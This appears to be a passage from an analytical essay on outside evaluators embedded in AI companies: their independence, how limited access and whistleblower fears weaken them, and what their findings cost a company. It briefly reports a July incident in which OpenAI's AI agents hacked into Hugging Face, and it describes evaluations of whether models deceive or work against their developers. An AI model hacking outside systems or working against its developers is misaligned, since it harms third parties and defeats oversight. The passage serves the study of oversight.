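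McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about. An honest company might make the same cuts for the same reasons, so the redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding anything discreditable. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

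### How independent METR and Accenture are

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence instead of treating it as yes-or-no. The paper is about audits of AI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision), so applying its grades to evaluators of a whole company stretches the scheme somewhat.

One of their scales rates who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation that the audited party pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires that someone other than the audited party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

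Accenture scores 2, but its joint business with Anthropic is a reason to rate it lower. METR falls between 2 and 3. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and gives it access voluntarily. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR says that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although AI companies provide access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. If METR quarreled with Anthropic, it would lose no fees but could lose the access on which much of its work depends.

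The other two scales measure how much the audited party could alter the evidence, and whether the auditor relies on the same technology as the system it checks. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. To the extent that METR and Accenture rely on logs that Anthropic keeps and could change, their evidence scores 1, however much of it they can read. Replacing Accenture with METR would therefore not raise the overall grade. That seems too harsh on METR, because it can also question employees, and a company that falsified its logs would risk an employee noticing.

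Shared technology could matter if evaluators use an AI model to read records they don't have time to read themselves. Suppose Claude and an AI auditor each miss a particular kind of fault in Claude's conduct 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. By the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes raises this to 12%. Adding copies of the same auditor helps little, since even ten copies whose mistakes correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent auditors. An evaluator with free Claude tokens would save money by using Claude, but a competitor's model, or a person who repeats the most important checks, would probably catch more.

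### The charge that METR is not neutral

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic reports a related complaint that METR came out of the AI safety movement, which also has links to Anthropic. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

METR's reply addresses the criticism about financial dependence better than the one about social ties. An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still hesitate to embarrass friends who work there. The reply also doesn't mention investors, who could support METR without being executives of an AI company. But few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do will know people at the leading companies, so a ban on social ties would leave very few evaluators to choose from.

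An evaluator's friendship with Anthropic's staff would suggest a bias toward leniency. METR's November findings are some evidence against such a bias, because they contradicted Anthropic's public report. But the finding that AI progress was accelerating wasn't wholly unwelcome to Anthropic, because it supported the slowdown Amodei had just called for.

Belonging to the safety movement could instead bias an evaluator toward finding danger. METR's conclusion that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe counts against this. So does the blogger thezvi's remark, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data. None of this rules out bias in either direction. A better test would be to give the same records to a second evaluator with different backers and friends and compare the conclusions.

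### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each agreement covers a defined task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training gave models a reason to work against the company, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

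The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models as they work. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making the models safer, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than an auditor. It reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion, which at least suggests that it wants to remain a separate company.

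thezvi considers the four good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator who looks at one training run can be very thorough about that run without noticing that the company broke a promise elsewhere. OpenAI says that the scope of each engagement has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

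### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

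All three had worked closely on METR's report about a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the November announcement, they argued that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Both accounts could be partly true, because a confidentiality policy may forbid the conversations that help an evaluator most. Deterrence also depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less from them, even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals.

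### Why an auditor may have to blur its sources

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). An informant knows about misconduct and can report it to someone with the power to investigate. The wrongdoer can't see the report but can see whether an investigation follows, and can threaten to punish the informant if it does.

Suppose an engineer knows that her manager skipped a safety test. The manager would lose 4 units if he were investigated and 5 if he had to replace her. He threatens to dismiss her if an evaluator investigates, and she needs her job, so she stays silent. If the evaluator investigates only after a tip, there is no investigation. The threat saves the manager 4 units, and he loses nothing by making it because he never has to carry it out.

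If the evaluator also investigates half of the teams it has heard nothing from, the manager faces an investigation half the time even when the engineer stays silent. Each time, he has to dismiss an innocent person to keep his threat credible, so his average loss is half of 9, or 4.5. Without the threat, the engineer would report him and he would lose only 4, so he does better not to threaten her.

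In this example, the manager no longer gains by threatening the engineer once the evaluator investigates more than 44% of the silent teams. If the evaluator also leaves a quarter of tips without any visible response, 33% is enough, because the manager then gains less from the engineer's silence. An evaluator who follows up every tip and nothing else may therefore receive fewer tips than one who ignores some. The drawback of investigating silent teams and ignoring some tips is that the evaluator investigates more honest teams and leaves some misconduct unpunished.

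Embedded evaluators could apply this idea by interviewing randomly chosen staff as well as volunteers, and by publishing a claim only after finding documents that could also have been its source. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters reported in October that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe evaluators as they worked. An observer in the room would know who had said what, so obscuring the source afterward would not protect the speaker.

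OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a similar weakness. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious claims, which lowers the false-alarm rate. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked. Because only certain employees may speak to Apollo, OpenAI may be able to guess who it was. Establishing the claim from other evidence is safer for the informant. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can still draw an adverse inference.

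### What a bad finding could cost

None of these arrangements includes a fine, so the loss in the deterrence condition has to come from the reactions of people who read the findings. If evaluators would expose a violation worth $100 million to the company half the time and raise no false alarms, the loss must be at least $200 million to deter it, or 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Even a mild reaction from customers could be enough, unless redactions leave many of them unconvinced.

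The detection rate is uncertain too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams. If six people can read 5% of a company's internal records, chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing a problem that appears in one record and an 87% chance of seeing one that appears in 40. A small team may deter a company from neglecting its safety rules for months, but not from hiding a single bad test result. Employees who tell the evaluators where to look could improve those odds considerably.

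Investors could impose the largest losses. Anthropic was preparing in November to sell shares to the public, and a 1% fall in the value of a trillion-dollar company is $10 billion. But investors care mainly about profit. METR reported as a matter of safety that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, yet that news could attract investors. They are more likely to punish a finding that could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a market.

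Regulators can also use what evaluators publish. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate about the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether this attention will lead to penalties, since Trump has praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

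A company could also avoid a bad finding by ending the evaluator's access. This would embarrass Anthropic so soon after its pledge, and customers might suspect it was hiding something. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire after a few months or weeks, and fewer people will notice when a contract expires than when a company cancels it.
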